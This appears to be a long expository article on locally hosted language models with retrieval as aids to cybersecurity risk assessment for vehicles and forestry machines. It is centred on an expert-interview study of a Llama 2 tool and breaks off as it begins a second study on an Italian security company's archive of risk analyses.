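# Human oversight of locally hosted language models in cybersecurity risk assessment for safety-critical systems

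## How a cybersecurity risk assessment is made, and what a local language model adds

A cybersecurity risk assessment is a structured study of how an attacker could cause harm through a technical system. Assessors list what needs protection, work out who could threaten it and how, judge how feasible and harmful each attack would be, and decide how to respond to each one. Manufacturers of vehicles, industrial plant and mobile machinery do this while they design a product, and again when it changes. The result is usually a long table with one row per threat, which other engineers use when they build the product.

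Some teams now draft parts of that table with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. If the design documents must not leave the organisation, the team can use a locally hosted model, which runs on hardware the organisation controls, so prompts and documents stay in-house.

### Why a cyberattack on a machine is a safety matter

A cyberattack on a software-controlled machine weighing many tonnes can crush someone, as well as expose data or stop work. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (Mohamad, Avula and colleagues, 2024) describes a planned worksite where a driverless forwarder, the vehicle that carries logs out of the forest, works alongside harvesters with human drivers. A drone may help detect people who come too close. An intruder who interferes with the link between the drone and the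 forwarder can disable this safety function without tampering with any brakes or sensors.

In tests for *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, published in January 2019, researchers at the security company Trend Micro took control of remote-controlled tower cranes, industrial cranes and mobile hoists at working sites. They judged commercial garage door remotes to be better protected, because those at least change their code with each use.

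Ordinary safety engineering covers only part of the problem because it deals with parts that fail by chance, whereas an attacker chooses which part to target and when. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes microcontrollers that run every calculation twice and compare the results, a design certified to the highest automotive safety level. Researchers have still made such chips misbehave by deliberately injecting faults.

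Someone has to think through the attacks, and people who can do this are scarce. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), a survey of 1,080 professionals for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 76% of organisations had trouble attracting security staff and 71% had trouble keeping them. A third named the security of industrial control systems among the skills they most needed. Large enterprises made up 83% of the sample, and the small ones reported more difficulty.

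ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers, and 29% said their team needed risk assessment skills. Only AI and cloud security were named more often. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60% of organisations have teams that lack the right skills. ISC2 sells certification and SANS sells training, so both have a reason to find a skills gap, but the ENISA figures also indicate one.

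None of these surveys counts the people who understand both security and a particular kind of machine, and there must be far fewer of them. Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment*, cite numerous industry and government reports suggesting that many makers of farm equipment do not fully understand the cyber threats to their products. Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, start from the same shortage in software teams. Many teams have at most two security specialists, which leaves the assessment to engineers trained in something else.

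### From assets to treatment

Two standards shape most of the work described here. ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, covers road vehicles and sets out a form of assessment called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial automation and control systems. Neither is designed for forestry or farm machinery. Mohamad and colleagues found no security standard specific to forestry and plan to adapt both.

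*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) notes that ISO/SAE 21434 sets out what analysts must do but leaves open how they do it. Before the first step, the team describes the system's boundary, functions, components and connections, along with any assumptions, such as that certain messages are encrypted in transit.

**Assets.** An asset is anything of value that an attack could damage. The analyst pairs each asset with the property that matters, usually confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered it) or availability, and records the damage scenario that follows if that property fails. In Abouelnaga and Jakobs's example, the asset is the data sent to the brakes, the property is integrity, and the damage scenario is a high-speed collision after the car brakes fully for no reason. In IEC 62443 practice, analysts also separate primary assets,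 the functions or information whose loss or corruption would cause the harm, from the components that support them. For example, steering is a primary asset and the steering controller is a supporting one. A team that lists only components will tend to miss threats to the functions and information they support.

A threat scenario describes how the property could fail. For the brakes, an attacker could send counterfeit messages over the CAN bus, the network that connects a vehicle's controllers. Teams find such scenarios through group discussion or checklists. The best-known checklist, STRIDE, covers six kinds of threat, including false identity and unauthorised privileges.

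An attack path is the sequence of steps an attacker takes to carry out a threat. Analysts often draw alternative paths as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the root and single actions at the leaves. Branches are joined by OR if any one of them is enough, and by AND if the attacker needs all of them. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe a rule from EVITA, a European research project on vehicle security, that gives branches joined by OR the rating of the easiest one and branches joined by AND the rating of the hardest.

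Assessors rate the feasibility of each attack path as high, medium, low or very low, where high means an easy attack. ISO/SAE 21434 contains three example methods for doing this. The simplest is based only on where the attacker must be: high for an attack over a network, medium for an adjacent position, low for local access and very low for physical access. The second uses numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scheme for grading software flaws. The third, the attack-potential method, adds up points for time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment, with more points meaning a harder attack.

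**Impact.** Analysts rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy damage to road users, each as severe, major, moderate or negligible. In ISO/SAE 21434 this step comes before attack path analysis, but the order makes little difference to the result because the severity of a collision does not depend on how someone caused it.

The risk value combines impact and feasibility into a whole number from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Most teams read it off a matrix. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives 5 with high feasibility and 3 with low feasibility, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). Breier and Hou add that a severe impact with very low feasibility gives only 2. These numbers are ranks rather than probabilities, so a risk of 4 is not twice a risk of 2.

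**Treatment.** The team then avoids the risk (by dropping the feature), reduces it, shares it with another party, or retains it. The team records its reasons if it shares the risk or retains it based on an assumption.

### One row, with invented numbers

An operator might, for example, drive a forwarder remotely from a control room. The machine calculates its position from satellite signals and stops automatically at the edge of any area where people work on foot. Mohamad and colleagues list false satellite signals among the known threats to driverless haul trucks in mines, and consider the mining threats highly relevant to forestry.

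The asset is the position data, and the security property is integrity. In the damage scenario, the forwarder drives into a worker because its computer places it forty metres from its true position. In the threat scenario, an attacker transmits counterfeit satellite signals. The attack path has three steps: the attacker buys a programmable radio, parks on a forest road within range, and sends signals slightly stronger than the real ones.

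A worker could die, so the safety impact is severe. An analyst might call the operational impact major, the financial impact moderate and the privacy impact negligible, but the calculation below uses only the safety impact. The table scores feasibility using the attack-potential points that Breier and Hou reproduce from the standard. The level in each row is invented.

| Factor | Range of points | As designed | With a cross-check |
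|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 to 19 | up to a week: 1 | up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | 0 to 8 | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | 0 to 11 | public: 0 | restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 to 10 | moderate: 4 | moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | 0 to 9 | specialised: 4 | specialised: 4 |
| Sum | | 12 | 21 |
| Feasibility | | high | low |
| Risk value (severe impact) | | 5 | 3 |

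A sum of up to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. As designed, the machine scores 12, and the risk is 5.

The team chooses to reduce the risk. The forwarder will compare its satellite position with the distance its wheels have turned, and will stop if the two differ by more than a set limit. An attacker must then shift the false position slowly enough to stay under that limit, which takes more skill, more preparation and some knowledge of the limit. This raises the sum to 21 and lowers the risk to 3. The impact stays the same because a successful attack would still kill the worker. Someone with authority must still decide whether a risk of 3 is acceptable.

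The arithmetic is simple, and the difficulty is in choosing the ratings. Suppose a second analyst argues that strangers on a forest road attract attention, and rates the original window of opportunity as difficult (10 points) instead of moderate (4). The sum becomes 18 and the feasibility drops to medium, although both analysts have followed the standard. The method based only on the attacker's position would probably also give medium, because an attacker within radio range counts as adjacent.

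Such disagreement is common in practice. Breier and Hou cite industry authors who found that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. Breier and Hou also rated one hardware attack, in which an electromagnetic pulse makes a chip skip a security check, and varied only what attackers already know and who has access to the part. Depending on these two factors, the attack received each of the four feasibility ratings, and its risk value for a major impact ranged from 1 to 4. This range should not be taken as typical, because the scale is most sensitive for physical attacks on vehicle electronics. Still, it shows that a risk value without its reasons is nearly useless to a reviewer, whether it comes from an analyst or a language model.

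### What a security level measures

The process under IEC 62443 is different. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series* (2020), from an industry alliance that promotes the standards, lists seven steps. The team identifies the system, makes a rough initial risk assessment, and divides the system into zones and conduits. It then compares the initial risk with what is tolerable and, if the risk is too high, makes a detailed assessment. Finally, it documents the resulting security requirements and asks the asset owner, the organisation accountable for the installation, to approve them.

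*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) defines a zone as a group of assets that share security requirements, and a conduit as the controlled path between zones or to an outside network. On the forwarder, the position receiver and the drive controller might form one zone, and the radio link to the control room might be a conduit.

Each zone and conduit then gets a target security level, which describes the attacker it must withstand:

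- SL 1: casual or accidental violation.
- SL 2: deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation.
- SL 3: deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation.
- SL 4: the same kind of attack with extended resources and high motivation. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) gives state-backed groups as the typical case.

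*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) explains that analysts can set a separate security level for each of seven groups of requirements, so the forwarder's control zone might need SL 3 for integrity but only SL 1 for confidentiality. It also distinguishes the target level from the level a product can provide and the level the finished installation achieves.

The ISO/SAE 21434 risk value and the IEC 62443 security level (SL) are easy to confuse because both are small whole numbers. A risk value of 4 indicates a high risk from a threat, whereas SL 4 calls for strong protection. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) warns that security levels also do not translate into the safety integrity levels that safety engineers use. The two fields do overlap at SL 1, the lowest security level, where railway safety standards directly cover more than half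 of the 41 requirements.

### How retrieval gives a model the documents

A language model on its own answers from its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. Its training data may have included a good deal about satellite spoofing in general, but it did not include this forwarder's interface specification. Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, supplies some of the missing information by searching a document store for passages related to a question and giving them to the model with the question.

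Software prepares the documents once, starting by splitting each one into passages, often a few hundred words long. A careless split can separate a table from its header or a rule from its exception. A second, smaller model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that works like a direction in space. Passages about similar things get similar directions. The software stores each embedding with the passage's text and source.

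When an engineer asks a question, the same small model turns the question into an embedding too, and the software compares it with every stored passage. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between question *q* and passage *p*:

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*p*‖)

A value near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are largely unrelated. The software can therefore match a question about how someone could falsify the forwarder's position to a passage headed "GNSS spoofing", even if the two share no words. It inserts the few best matches into the prompt with an instruction to answer from them, and the language model then writes its answer.

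Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on examples from one field, such as finished assessment rows. This can teach the model the layout and vocabulary of a TARA, but it is less suited to facts about one machine. The team needs many good examples and the computing power to train on them, and nobody can trace a given sentence to the page behind it. When a specification changes, the team has to train the model again, whereas with retrieval it replaces a file. Gültekin and colleagues chose retrieval for a forestry tool because it cost less than fine-tuning and let them trace which text the model had used. A team can also combine fine-tuning and retrieval.

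Retrieval lowers the rate of hallucination (output stated as fact that has no basis in the sources or the world) because the model is given the relevant text and need not fill a gap with something plausible. Hallucination can still occur, because the model generates its answer one word-piece at a time from learned probabilities, and no mechanism restricts it to the retrieved passages. It can misinterpret them or blend them with half-relevant material from its training.

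The search can also fail before the model starts. Similarity measures shared subject matter, not truth or applicability, so a passage about a train or last year's version of the machine may score highest. If the store contains nothing on the question, the software still returns the five nearest passages unless someone has set a minimum score. The answer can then look well sourced but be wrong for this machine.

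### Why teams host locally, and what it costs

A finished risk assessment is a ranked list of ways an attacker could use a product to hurt people, and it includes weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. The documents behind it contain network diagrams, component lists and sometimes a supplier's trade secrets. Contracts with customers and suppliers often forbid the manufacturer from passing this material on. Mohamad and colleagues mention forestry work on military sites, where the operation itself is confidential. Gültekin and colleagues worked under project rules that limited outside data sharing, and their documents were too sensitive to publish with the study.

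Commercial providers offer business terms under which they neither keep prompts nor train on them, which is enough protection for many companies. These terms do not help a manufacturer whose own contract prohibits disclosure to third parties, and the manufacturer cannot easily check that the provider follows them. Local hosting has its own security problem, because the document store gathers the most sensitive files in one searchable place. The organisation must restrict access to the store and keep the software up to date.

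Local hosting also limits the choice of model. The organisation needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and hardware with enough memory to hold it. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, seven billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good workstation graphics card, and 70 billion take up 140 gigabytes. Compression to 4 bits reduces this to 3.5 and 35 gigabytes, with some loss of accuracy. The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters and need about 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits, which requires a server with several specialised processors. "Locally hosted" therefore covers anything from a laptop to a machine room, and a result from a small model on a laptop is weak evidence about a large model on a server, or the reverse.

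Memory use also grows with context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, because the model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word). Llama 2 7B, Meta's 2023 model that Gültekin and colleagues used, needs about half a megabyte per token at 16 bits, so its full window of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 English words, takes about 2 gigabytes. Five retrieved passages of 300 words each fill half that window, and the system description, the question and the answer must fit in the rest. A whole risk assessment does not fit in the window. Newer open-weight models accept far longer texts and use less memory per token, but a long prompt still takes memory and time on a small machine.

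Whatever hardware the model runs on, someone has to decide whether its output may go into the assessment. In expert review, a qualified person checks the output before anyone uses it and has the authority to change or reject it. The main weakness of expert review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine did not flag. In the forwarder example, a reviewer might accept wrong advice by approving a draft rating of "difficult" for the window of opportunity without asking who uses the forest road. A reviewer might also check every line of a draft on false satellite signals without noticing that it leaves out an attacker who jams the real ones.

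## Forestry machines: twelve experts try a local model

Gültekin and colleagues gave a locally hosted model to twelve experts in machine safety and security and asked which parts of a risk assessment they would let it do. The study began as a master's thesis by Gultekin and Lilja (2024) at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The thesis, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Autonomous Forestry Machines*, describes how they built the tool and quotes the experts at length. The 2025 paper, which adds their four supervisors as authors, is shorter and proposes a successor.

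The setting is AGRARSENSE, an EU-funded project in which 52 partners develop technology for farming and forestry. Komatsu Forest, which makes forestry machines, coordinates the project. RISE, a state-owned Swedish research institute, works on the safety and security of the forestry machines. RISE researchers devised the worksite from the previous section, with its driverless forwarder and drone. The tool was meant to help assess that worksite under IEC 62443.

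### Two rounds of building and asking

The students built a first version, showed it to three experts, rebuilt it, and showed the result to twelve experts. The first version had only two documents in its store. The three experts found the risks it listed accurate but too general, and wanted risks specific to the machine. For example, a driverless vehicle standing idle in the woods faces risks that a generic list will not contain.

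The experts wanted such a tool first of all to find threats, because forest sites are remote and the threats there are not always obvious. They also wanted help with threat actors, severity and likelihood, and a redundancy check, in which the practitioner makes the assessment and then compares it with the model's findings. All of them knew that language models make things up with great confidence, so they asked for a tool that followed a standard, explained its reasoning and called for expert verification where needed.

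A security expert at RISE then explained IEC 62443 to the students using a railway example. The students rewrote their prompts so that the output would follow the example's structure. This was sensible, since they had no finished forestry assessment to copy, but it also built the railway example into the tool.

### How the tool worked

The students could not use commercial models hosted on someone else's servers, for confidentiality reasons. They tried Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters but ran out of memory, so they used the 7-billion version. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it took about 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, but its quality was noticeably worse. In the second round they used 8 bits, which took about 6 gigabytes, and each answer took between 7 and 20 seconds. An ordinary gaming graphics card can run this setup, so the study fairly represents what a small team could set up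 cheaply in 2024.

They set the temperature to 0.2. Temperature controls how much chance enters the model's choice of the next token. The model gives every possible token *i* a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Gultekin and Lilja wanted little creativity but enough randomness for new ideas. A token that is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is 32 times as likely at 0.2, because the ratio is raised to the fifth power. A low temperature makes answers more consistent between runs, but not more accurate. If the model tends to give a wrong answer, it will repeat that answer more reliably at a low temperature.

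The document store held IEC 62443 material, other standards related to forestry, some EU regulations, definitions from the project, and finished risk assessments from shipping and the railways. It also held MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. At first, everything was in one store, and the model did not recognise what an ATT&CK technique was when asked about one. The students moved the catalogue into a separate store, and the answers improved in their trials. That fits how retrieval works, because a general question about spoofing can match dozens of catalogue entries and project documents about equally well, and only a few passages fit into the prompt.

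Before storing the documents, a program removed web formatting, punctuation, special characters and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). It also converted the documents and the users' prompts to lower case so that three spellings of the project's name would match. One expert then found that the model could confuse STRIDE, the threat checklist, with the verb "stride", because only the capitals had distinguished them.

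The rest of the cleaning may have done less obvious damage. Common lists of stop words include "not", and removing it from a security requirement reverses the meaning. Removing punctuation runs clause numbers together. This kind of cleaning suits older search software that counts words, but modern embedding models are trained on ordinary sentences and generally work best on them.

Another expert saw the railway mentioned where the forestry project should have been. Gultekin and Lilja compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, but they had only put files in the model's store, not trained it. The more likely cause is the search, which can return a passage about a train's radio link for a question about a forwarder's. A small model then copies the passage's nouns along with its ideas. A reader will notice a misplaced mention of a train, but could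 easily miss a railway assumption, such as a fenced track or a trained driver in the cab, if the model carried it over without mentioning railways.

Before every question, the model received an instruction to answer from the retrieved text, admit when it did not know, and keep the answer concise. Gültekin and colleagues also mention instructions to explain in detail and reason step by step. The request for brevity conflicts with these, and missing reasons became one of the main complaints.

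### The document the experts judged

The twelve experts mainly assessed a risk assessment document that the students had prepared with the tool. It covered primary assets, secondary assets (the supporting components), threat actors and the general threat landscape. It also had a table of initial risks, estimates of how likely someone was to attempt each threat, and two attack trees. The document included one sample of a different task, in which the model commented on existing assessments from shipping and the railways.

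This covers only the early steps of an assessment. Gultekin and Lilja point out that a full assessment can run to hundreds of pages, and they deliberately limited the scope. The contents they list don't include zones, target security levels or risk treatment.

The students had the model write the document in parts, with a separate prompt for each part, and revised the prompts until they liked the results. They ran each final prompt at least five times and chose one of the outputs. The thesis describes the chosen output as the best in one place and as the most typical of the rest in another, while the paper gives only the second description. The students then put the pieces together by hand, made the tables and wrote the section headings.

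The twelve interviews took place between June and August 2024 and lasted 39 to 79 minutes each. Four participants worked in cybersecurity, three in safety and five in both. Their experience ranged from 2 to 30 years. They went through the document part by part with the students, tried the tool themselves for 10 to 15 minutes, and filled in a short survey.

The participants typed 65 prompts in these trials, 23 of which reworded an earlier one. The most active participant typed 11 and the least active 2. A typical prompt had about 118 characters, or some twenty words. Seven participants asked for primary assets, which the students had suggested as a first prompt, and seven asked for threats. Others asked about the system's core functions, the applicable EU directives, or the attack tree for a ransomware attack on the driverless vehicle.

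The experts had time for little more than a first impression. Several were still learning how to phrase a question when the session ended. One observed that the answers were slowly getting better, and another concluded that the tool did best on questions that matched its documents. The experts also asked safety questions, which the tool's documents did not cover.

### Why nobody trusted the result

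In the survey, none of the twelve experts rated the generated assessment as trustworthy. In the interviews, six said they would not trust it, citing inaccuracies, inconsistencies and missing information.

Eight of the twelve experts thought parts of the model's output were inaccurate. The most serious error was in the list of primary assets, which should be functions or information. The model mixed functions with use cases and hardware. In the forwarder example, this would put "position data", "carrying logs to the road" and "vehicle" in one list as the same kind of thing. The rest of the assessment builds on that list. If "vehicle" is the asset, the analyst asks how someone could damage or steal a vehicle, and may never ask what happens when the position is forty metres wrong.

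The experts also found the model's figures for damage potential and risk level arbitrary. The model often gave no reasons for them, and the reasons it did give made little sense to the experts. One said they would not trust a language model to do mathematics at all. The missing reasons are the bigger problem, because an expert can disagree with a rating like "window of opportunity: moderate" but has to redo the assessment to check a bare "risk: 4".

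One participant found a logical error in an attack scenario. The model had correctly written that an amplification attack, which makes other computers flood a network with traffic, could exhaust the network. It then wrote that an intruder gained access as a result, but exhausting a network does not let anyone in. Each step sounds like something from a security textbook, so a reader without security training would probably accept the sequence. In an attack tree, such an error creates a path that no attacker can follow, and the team may spend money blocking it.

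Nine participants missed information they would expect in an assessment. There was no description of the system, no diagram of it, and nothing on the hardware that ran the software. No asset had an owner. One expert noted that a section left out the base station and the 5G network, which on a remote site are what an attacker could most easily reach. (Attackers need not go near a machine whose radio link they can disturb from the road.)

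Five of the twelve experts found parts of the model's output too generic. The attack tree referred to "unauthorised users" without saying who they might be, and the assets included entries like "Software Component" that would fit any computerised product. The asset list left out the drone's navigation, image recognition and automated decisions, which make this worksite unusual. The model also tied each threat to a single machine, such as the drone or the driverless vehicle, although an attack on the drone can make the vehicle dangerous.

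Seven experts still considered the threat actors, the description of the primary assets and the attack scenarios correct enough to appear in a real assessment for the project. Some of them must also have been among the eight who found errors, and the two groups were sometimes talking about the same section. Six called the document useful and relevant despite its vagueness. A participant with 30 years of experience saw the vagueness as an advantage, because specialists chase unusual risks and can miss the obvious ones.

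Experts also praised the structure, which followed the standard and included the main elements. Part of the credit belongs to the students, who had written the prompts to follow the steps of IEC 62443 and had added the headings and tables themselves. The model contributed the content under the headings, and the complaints were about that content. One participant said the structure was somewhat accurate to the standard but the detail was not.

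### Why ten would use it anyway

Ten of the twelve participants (83%) said in the survey that they would use a language model in their work. This seems odd, because none of them trusts its output.

Some of the oddity comes from the wording. According to the paper, the ten would use "our LLM", meaning this tool. The thesis makes a much weaker claim from the same answers, that the ten would use such tools, or a language model in some capacity. The scale had three degrees of agreement, three of disagreement and no middle option apart from "I don't know". Someone who was mildly interested had to choose "slightly agree", and so may be counted among the ten.

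The main explanation is that the experts wanted to use the model for tasks other than writing the assessment. They most liked the idea of using it as a critic. In the paper, nine participants found it useful to have a model review a finished assessment and suggest improvements; in the thesis, ten opinions on this role were positive and none were negative. Four liked the idea of brainstorming with the model, for example to identify a threat actor that the assessor had not considered. Others wanted it to find information in long documents, and one wanted it to point to the exact row containing a requirement.

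None of these jobs depends on the model being right, though the experts did not spell this out. Suppose the forwarder's assessor has finished her table and asks the model what is missing. She can dismiss a silly suggestion in a minute, and if the model overlooks something, her table is no worse than before. If the model writes the table instead, a wrong row stays in it until somebody notices, and nothing on the page shows that a row is missing. In such jobs, an expert can therefore distrust every sentence the model produces and still benefit from using it as a critic.

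Eight participants spoke positively about using generated text as a baseline to rework, and one suggested using it either at the start or as a check at the end. There is separate research on whether the expert or the model should go first, but the forestry study did not compare the two orders.

However, the experts had little basis for preferring the model as a critic. No participant asked it to criticise a finished assessment during the trials, according to the activities that Gültekin and colleagues list. The experts judged this role from a sample in the prepared document, where the model commented on shipping and railway assessments. The document store also held assessments from those two industries, so the model's sources may have included the text it was criticising or something close to it. A forestry assessment written from scratch would be a harder test. *LLM-Assisted TARA*, a thesis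 on vehicle assessments, measured how often a model in this role agreed with experts.

Participants also said that a check by the model could increase their confidence in their own assessment. Whether it should depends on what share of real gaps the model finds. If it catches only one in ten, an assessor learns almost nothing when it finds no gaps, and may stop looking. Nobody knows this share for the forestry tool. Gültekin and colleagues conclude that language models can identify aspects that people overlook, but their evidence is the experts' opinion that this could happen. They describe no case in which the model supplied a real threat missing from an expert's finished list.

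Using the model to search documents also carries risk. Users can easily check an answer that names the file and the row. But several prompts asked the model to explain the system or a security concept, and one participant asked how to protect an encryption key. People ask such questions when they do not know the answer, so those most likely to ask are less able than a security specialist to recognize a bad reply.

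The study was motivated by the shortage of security experts, but it included no non-experts. All twelve participants had experience with risk assessments, and the tasks they were willing to give the model require someone who can judge its suggestions. The participant with 30 years of experience warned that the document would be dangerous in the hands of a non-expert who "blindly trusts what it gives". The findings therefore support using the tool to save experts time, but provide little evidence that it could replace an expert the team does not have.

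It is also uncertain whether the tool would save time. Three participants pointed out that possible errors mean extra manual checking, and the students did not time anyone working with and without the tool.

### Checkpoints and source logs

Gültekin and colleagues respond to the distrust with a plan for a different design. They would replace the single model with several agents. An agent here is a language model with its own instructions and tools that carries out one part of a larger task. Each agent would handle one activity under IEC 62443:

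- One identifies the primary assets and prepares supporting material, such as a diagram of how data flows or a list of the software components.
- Another uses this material to generate threats and refine them.
- A preprocessing agent removes ambiguous and irrelevant text from what the search returns, before the other agents see it.
- A further agent gathers evidence about the risks and their treatment for an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure.
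- An orchestrator keeps the steps in the order that the standard requires and stops the process at fixed points for a human decision.

At these checkpoints the expert acts as an auditor. For example, the expert verifies one agent's list of risks before another agent calculates risk levels from it. The expert also makes sure that the output meets legal and ethical requirements. Each agent records the passages it used, with references to the standard, specification or earlier assessment they came from.

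A checkpoint after the asset list would have helped with the generated document, because correcting a dozen entries is far less work than correcting everything derived from them. For the forwarder, the expert could have replaced "vehicle" with "position data" before the next agent looked for threats. In the study, the experts saw the assets, threats and attack trees together, after errors in the asset list had already affected the rest.

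With the source log, a reviewer could have caught the stray railway reference by seeing that a statement about forestry came with a passage from a railway file. But the log records only what the software gave the model, so an expert still has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the statement. A log also cannot show a source for a threat that the model never mentioned.

The preprocessing agent calls for some caution because it removes text as irrelevant before anyone checks it. The students' own cleaning program had a similar purpose and produced the STRIDE error. A language model doing this job could discard an exception to a rule because it looked like a digression. It would be prudent to keep the original passage in the log beside the cleaned version.

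An orchestrator that is itself a language model poses a similar difficulty. A model instructed to stop for human approval will usually do so, but that is not reliable enough when the next step depends on the approval. The stop ought to be ordinary program code that cannot continue without a recorded decision.

The plan also reverses the arrangement the experts liked best, in which they would write the assessment and the model would criticise it. Instead, the agents write and the expert criticises their work at several checkpoints per assessment. This is more orderly than giving the expert a finished document, but automation bias does the most harm in this arrangement. An expert who has approved eleven reasonable lists may not read the twelfth carefully. Gültekin and colleagues do not estimate how long the checkpoints would take or say what should happen if an expert approves nearly everything.

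They said their next projects would be the agent system and a trial in other safety-critical industries. They do not appear to have published the agent system by October 2026. Other groups have built similar tools. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, in *An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, present six agents for small organisations that cannot afford a consultant. *From Manual to Automated Cyber Risk Assessment* describes an open-source threat modelling tool that uses several agents and retrieval, tried on healthcare cases. The closest work on collecting evidence is *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), which concerns compliance with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. None of these papers tests the forestry group's checkpoints with its experts.

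### How much weight the study can bear

Llama 2 was already old when the experts saw it. Meta released it in July 2023 and its successor, Llama 3, in April 2024, two months before the first of the twelve interviews. Gultekin and Lilja acknowledge that Llama 3 8B, which is only slightly larger than the model they used, had overtaken it in some benchmarks. Far more capable open-weight models have appeared since, and a later section compares some of them on vehicle assessments. This study therefore does not prove that local models in general cannot write a decent asset list.

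A newer model would not necessarily remove all the faults, because several came from the way the students set up the tool. Gultekin and Lilja trace the railway content and the STRIDE error to their documents and their cleaning program. The other causes in the table are inferences from their description.

| Fault | Probable cause | Would a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Railway content in a forestry assessment | Railway assessment in the store as an example | Partly; labelling or removing the file would help more |
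| STRIDE confused with the verb | Lower-casing of documents and prompts | Probably, from context; keeping the capitals is simpler |
| Functions and hardware mixed as primary assets | Small model; standards with differing definitions | Probably a good deal |
| Risk figures without reasons | Small model; no visible scoring of separate factors | Partly; the form should require the reasons |
| No system description or diagram | No such part in the students' outline | No; someone has to ask for it |
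| Assets that fit any system | Few documents about this worksite; small model | Partly; it still needs the documents |

Most of the interviewees were judging work that their own colleagues had supervised, for a project in which their employer had a stake. According to the paper, eleven of the twelve came from one company, which it calls B and the thesis identifies as RISE. The twelfth worked for Komatsu. Two of the paper's authors, Mazen Mohamad and Marvin Damschen, work at RISE and supervised the thesis. RISE lists Damschen as the leader of its forestry team in AGRARSENSE.

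People in that position tend to be kind, at least about a tool's future, so their goodwill counts for less than strangers' would. Their criticism and their knowledge of the worksite, which an outsider would have lacked, count for more. The selection of outputs also adds weight to the criticism, because the experts distrusted the document even though the students had chosen each part from at least five versions. A user who takes the first answer would sometimes get something worse.

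Twelve people is also a very small sample. Even if the experts had been chosen at random, a result of ten out of twelve would be compatible with a true share of about 52% to 98%. If none of the twelve trust such a document, the true share who do could still be as high as about 26%. The experts were not chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The researchers did not measure the tool's accuracy. Eight experts found inaccuracies, but that number would be the same whether each had found one wrong row or fifty. To measure the errors, the researchers would have needed a reference assessment of the same worksite, made by experts who had not seen the model's version. They could then have counted how many of the model's threats were real and how many real threats it missed. Opinions alone cannot show whether the second version of the tool was better than the first, or how much a newer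 model would improve on either.

Such weaknesses are common in the field. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined all 72 papers on language models that appeared at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, checking for nine common methodological flaws, and found at least one in every paper. The forestry study was not among the 72, and for a small workshop paper it is fairly open about its limits. It acknowledges that its group of participants was small and uniform and that the choice of model may have affected the findings.

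The paper and the thesis differ in some details. The paper lists 33 documents in the store, and the thesis lists 45. The participant from outside RISE, whom the thesis describes as a project manager, is number 1 in the paper and number 5 in the thesis, so readers cannot tell which opinions came from the only participant whose employer would build the machine. The three experts in the first round have 2, 30 and 20 years of experience in the paper, but 2, 18 and 25 in the thesis. None of these differences alters the main findings, though the number of documents would matter to anyone repeating the experiment.

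The study cannot be repeated exactly because the documents are confidential. But the questions are public, and CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the supplementary material as a separate publication. Another manufacturer could put the same questions to its own experts, using its own documents and a newer model.

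## Risk and hazard analyses: how much experts had to correct

The forestry experts gave their opinion of an unscored document, but in other studies experts marked a model's output item by item. The study closest to a cybersecurity assessment comes from an Italian company that has worked in civil and military security for over 30 years. In *Beyond Words*, Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues (2024) had language models reanalyse scenarios from more than 50 of the company's finished risk analyses.

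### Re-analysing a security company's archive

Each scenario is an excerpt from an interview about the system under assessment. In one, an in-house team wrote a login application and released it without testing. The company supplied 300 scenarios, and the researchers dropped 107, partly because they contained sensitive data. Pairing the remaining 193 with the risks the company's analysts had assigned to them gave 1,283 samples. Each risk consists of a threat and a vulnerability from numbered lists in a 1995 Italian military security standard. The untested login application, for example, has the threat "asynchronous attack" and the vulnerability "untested software applications".

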